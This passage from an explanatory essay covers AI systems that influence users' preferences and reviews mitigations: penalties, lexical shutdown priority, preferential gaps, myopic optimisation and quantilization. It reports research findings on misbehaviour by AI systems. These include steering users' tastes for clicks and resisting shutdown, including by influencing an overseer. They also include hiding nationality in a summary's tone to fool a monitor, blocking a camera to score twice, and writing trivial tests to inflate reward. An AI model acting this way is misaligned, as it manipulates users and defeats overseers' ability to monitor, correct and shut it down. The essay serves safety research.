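Without the penalty, a compensation that is 10% short leads the recommender to steer users whose chances are between 46% and 50%. With the penalty, it steers nobody, but some users who prefer pandas get cats. Users lose the most when the compensation was already exact. A user whose chance is just below 56% then loses about 0.22 clicks per visit, or 19% of the task value available to them. If users' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only 6% are affected, and the average loss over all users is about 0.006 clicks per visit.

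The best way to reduce this loss is to measure the compensation more accurately. Halving the error bound halves the penalty and cuts the average loss to about a quarter, because fewer users lose and each loses less. Replacement also needs a smaller penalty than compensation. If at most 10% of the induced change leaks into the estimate of the original taste, a penalty of about 0.175 clicks per changed user is enough.

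Longer plans require a larger penalty, which loses many more clicks. With 20 posts, a user whose preferences have changed can click 19 more, so the penalty has to be 1.9 clicks. The recommender then withholds pandas from everyone below 70%, and a user just below that threshold loses about 1.3 of a possible 2.3 clicks.

A penalty also requires its own estimate of influence. If the recommender detects only 80% of the changes it causes, the penalty for each detected change has to rise from 0.4 to 0.5. The problem is worse when the same user model supplies both the compensation and the penalty. If that model misses half the changes, the compensation is 50% short, leaving a gain of up to 2 clicks per changed user against an average penalty of only 0.2. If the model misses one kind of influence entirely, no penalty is large enough to deter it. The designer therefore needs a separate measure of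 influence, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

### What to measure the change against

Penalising every change gives the agent a reason to stop users from changing their minds even without its influence. Suppose a user's friends are about to win them over to pandas, and the recommender could prevent this by showing a duller selection that loses 0.3 clicks. If any change carries a penalty of 0.4, it shows the duller selection. The larger the penalty, the more task value the recommender will give up to keep the user as they are.

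The designer can instead penalise only departures from the counterfactual preferences, as the penalised recommender trained on simulated users partly did. But that penalty depends on the estimate of those preferences, which was already hard to get right.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, examines what can go wrong even when the AI knows everyone's preferences exactly. In its main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them breaks even after two steps and gains from the third step onwards. If the designer adds a one-time penalty of 1,000 for converting him, the AI still gains from the thirteenth step onwards. To deter the AI, a one-time penalty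 therefore has to grow with the planning horizon, or the penalty has to recur for as long as the change lasts.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the AI's reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he already was one when the AI learned his preferences, and he later changes his mind, the same objective makes the AI convert him back. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodically asking Bob for his preferences may not help, because once he is locked in, he will ask to stay that way.

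An AI that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can even have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would not make him happy. An AI that scores outcomes by this ambition urges him to become a poet, and he then dislikes being one.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each. Six can reward unwanted influence. Four of these score the AI's behaviour by the person's preferences at each moment, at the end, at the start, or as they would have developed naturally. A fifth uses one privileged set of preferences, and the sixth considers only the next step. The other two objectives avoid rewarding unwanted influence but are often too cautious to be useful. One forbids any departure from how the preferences would have developed naturally. The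 other lets the AI act only if every set of preferences the person might come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the AI does nothing under either objective.

These flaws involve no estimation error, so a margin for error cannot fix them. A designer has to decide which changes in preferences are acceptable before choosing how strongly to penalise the rest.

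In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose what amounts to an infinite penalty, although it concerns shutdown rather than preferences. Their design gives an instruction to shut down lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Designers therefore don't need to work out how large a penalty must be.

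Lexical priority suits instructions, because a person either gives one or does not. But influence comes in degrees, and nearly every post has a little. A recommender that gave lexical priority to avoiding influence would choose the post with the lowest estimated influence, however dull, even if the estimates differed only by noise. The designer could ignore influence below some threshold, but then a small estimation error could move a post across the threshold and by itself determine the choice.

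### Agents that lack a preference

An agent with a preferential gap between two options still lacks a preference when one of them improves slightly, so a small gain in influence would not decide its choice.

Thornley wants to use such gaps to make agents that do not resist shutdown, by training them to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent tries to do well in whatever time it has, but lacks a preference between more time and less. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

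Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, test a way of training this. They define a lack of preference by behaviour: an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. The agent faces the same small task many times in a row and cannot remember its earlier choices. For collecting coins worth c, it earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current round, k is the number of available trajectory lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, m is the most it could collect in that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long trajectory in the first two rounds receives a reward of 0.9 for a perfect long trajectory in the third and 1.11 for a perfect short one. The reward therefore favours varying the length, but an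 agent without a memory cannot alternate deliberately, so its best policy is to choose at random.

Cullen and colleagues note that this reward needs m to be only roughly right. In a new calculation using their λ of 0.9 and 32 rounds, setting m for long trajectories at half its correct value doubles the reward for each one, but the best policy chooses them only about 54% of the time instead of 50%. An ordinary maximiser would always choose the long trajectories, however small the error.

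Agents trained this way in small grids also did better than conventionally trained agents in new grids, collecting 74% of the coins available in their chosen time compared with 64–67%. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Qwen chose the longer trajectory 99.5% of the time and Llama 78.9%. Afterwards, both chose it about half the time and almost always did the best work possible in the time chosen.

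A harder test, which training had not covered, measured whether the models would accept lower scores to make a later shutdown more likely. In one prompt, a model is writing a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a speech scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a speech scoring 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers both scores by one point. Doing so raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, although the speech is worse whichever shutdown time occurs. An agent of the kind Thornley describes would refuse. Over 500 such prompts, training lowered the average probability of accepting this trade-off from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

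So the lack of preference carried over only partly to new situations. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delaying would have improved its work at every length. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often the model did this from 91% to 47%. This is the result closest to preference influence, but the model influenced the overseer in order to gain time, and nobody rewarded it for changing what the overseer wanted.

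### Whether the proposal transfers to preferences

To apply the idea to a recommender, a designer could replace trajectory lengths with tastes. The recommender would then prefer one outcome to another only if the user ends up with the same taste in both. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the following assessment is new.

Random choice is a safe way to set a shutdown time but a poor way to determine a user's tastes. If two captions are equally clickable and only one is persuasive, a recommender that chooses at random would use the persuasive one about half the time. That is better than a maximiser with a tiny residual incentive to steer users, which would always use it. But if only one caption in 50 is persuasive, picking a caption at random would use it 2% of the time, whereas training the recommender to make each taste equally likely would raise that to 50%.

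To compute the training reward, the designer also has to count how often each taste has resulted, which means measuring users' tastes after every round. The designer can only estimate these tastes, whereas a log records exactly when an agent shut down. The calculation above suggests that moderate errors in the estimates would do limited harm, as long as the measurement detects the change at all.

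A deeper difficulty is that clicks depend on taste. Suppose a few users come to like pandas elsewhere during the visit, so that both tastes are possible whichever posts the recommender shows. An agent that ignores how likely each taste is would simply add the clicks it expects under each. Five pandas earn about 5 clicks from users who end up loving pandas and none from the rest. Five cats earn about 0.97 from each group, or 1.94 in total, so the agent chooses pandas and converts users. If the designer instead divides each group's clicks by the most that group could give, as the c/m in the training reward does, cats score 1.19 and pandas score 1, so the agent chooses cats. The agent's choice therefore depends on how clicks are scaled, which Thornley's argument does not settle for preferences.

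Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the original proposal sets no limit on how many coins an agent can forgo. An agent that lacks preferences between trajectory lengths keeps choosing the short trajectory about half the time, however many coins the long one offers. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, but reply that an agent trained to collect the most coins overall would prefer longer trajectories, and that such agents are liable to resist shutdown.

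The objection is weaker for preferences, because the designer wants the agent to give up the gain from influencing users. It still applies where the change would be good for the user. A tutor, for example, should prefer leaving a student interested to leaving them bored.

### Looking less far ahead

An agent that plans only one step ahead ignores gains that arrive later. In Holtman's example, the agent shows a cat first, and its score excludes later clicks from converts, so errors in the designer's estimate of those clicks would not affect its choice.

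An agent that ignored the future completely would often be useless, so in *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, the overseer approves actions according to how useful they look for the future. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

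Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. The model described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With the short horizon, the model did roughly as well as is possible without the nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions. Training did not reward the first step for benefiting the second, just as it does not reward a short-sighted recommender for preparing a user for later posts.

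Another experiment tested errors in the approval itself. An agent in a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. The agent could score twice if it first blocked the camera with one box. With accurate approval, it did the task as intended at a horizon of one step but learned to block the camera at longer horizons. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task. Even with heavy noise, they found a horizon at which it did the task well without blocking the camera.

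The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The summariser learned to pass the nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. A recommender would have the same problem if its approval came from users' later clicks.

A short horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence people when the gain is immediate, as when an answer persuades the rater as they read it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that a short horizon can create a reason to influence people. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon will choose it, while one that plans further ahead will not.

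The method also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. They advise against using the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and fix. The best reply to the objection about performance is that some of the apparent loss is not real. In a third experiment, models wrote their own tests for a program and then wrote the program. The ordinary model scored higher on its training reward because it wrote tests that were trivial to pass, but the short-horizon model did better on independent tests.

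### Limiting departures from a trusted policy

A residual incentive that is large compared with β can overwhelm the KL penalty described earlier. A designer can get a firmer guarantee by limiting how much more likely any action may become, for example through quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2015. The agent ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by score, keeps the top share q, and picks from them at random in proportion to how likely the trusted policy was to take each. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy.

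Suppose the trusted policy gives a persuasive answer 1% of the time, and the agent keeps the top 10%. It then gives the persuasive answer at most 10% of the time, even if the score overrates that answer enormously. The cost is that the agent often passes over the best option. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top 10% average 0.95. Keeping only the top 2% raises the average to 0.99, but also raises the limit on persuasive answers to 50%. (These figures are new.)

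A developer can get a similar limit for a policy that has already been trained by measuring its KL divergence from the trusted one, without estimating the residual incentive. If the divergence for a single choice is 0.1, an action with an original probability of 1% can have risen to at most about 8%. If the divergence is 1, the limit is about 36%, and above 4.6 there is no limit.

Both limits weaken with repetition. A 10% chance of persuasion in each conversation becomes a 65% chance of at least one persuasive answer in ten conversations. If the recommender applies quantilization separately to each of five posts, keeping the top 10% each time, a particular sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as before. The designer should therefore apply quantilization to whole plans.

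The trusted policy must also rarely influence users. A company that uses last year's recommender as its trusted policy will keep whatever steering that recommender did. The loss in performance is easier to reduce, since a better trusted policy has better options among its top 10%. A designer can improve the trusted policy by training it on examples that people have checked, without using the doubtful score.

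### Believing the most pessimistic model

A designer who cannot tell which of several user models is right can score each plan under all of them and use the lowest score. In the earlier case where fixed and changing tastes produced the same click logs, showing five pandas had a corrected score of 2.0 if tastes were fixed and 0.66 if clicking changed them. Showing five cats scores 0.97 under both models, so a pessimistic recommender shows cats and does not steer the user.

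If tastes were fixed all along, this caution loses 1.03 clicks per visit without protecting anyone. The best remedy is to collect data that would show which model predicts wrongly, such as the return visits described earlier, and then discard that model.

Pessimism doesn't protect against an error that all the models share. Suppose a designer trains ten models on the same click logs, and all of them assume that tastes are fixed. Random variation in training may make them differ slightly, but all of them, including the most pessimistic, will score five pandas at about 2.0. Pessimism can protect against this error only if the models differ in their assumptions about how people change.

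Pessimism can even favour steering. Models tend to give similar scores to posts for which they have plenty of data, so their lowest scores for those posts are not much below the average. If the previous recommender steered users towards pandas, the logs will contain many posts about pandas, and a pessimistic successor will treat those posts as the safe choice.

### Combining methods

Compensation, influence penalties and pessimism all rely on models of the user, so one wrong assumption can make all three fail. Limits on the planning horizon and on departures from a trusted policy do not use a user model, so a designer who already has a penalty will usually gain more by adding one of these limits than by adding a second penalty based on the same model. If the model omits some kind of influence, the penalty for it is zero. But an agent that samples from the top tenth of a trusted policy's plans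 can still use that influence at most ten times as often as the trusted policy did.
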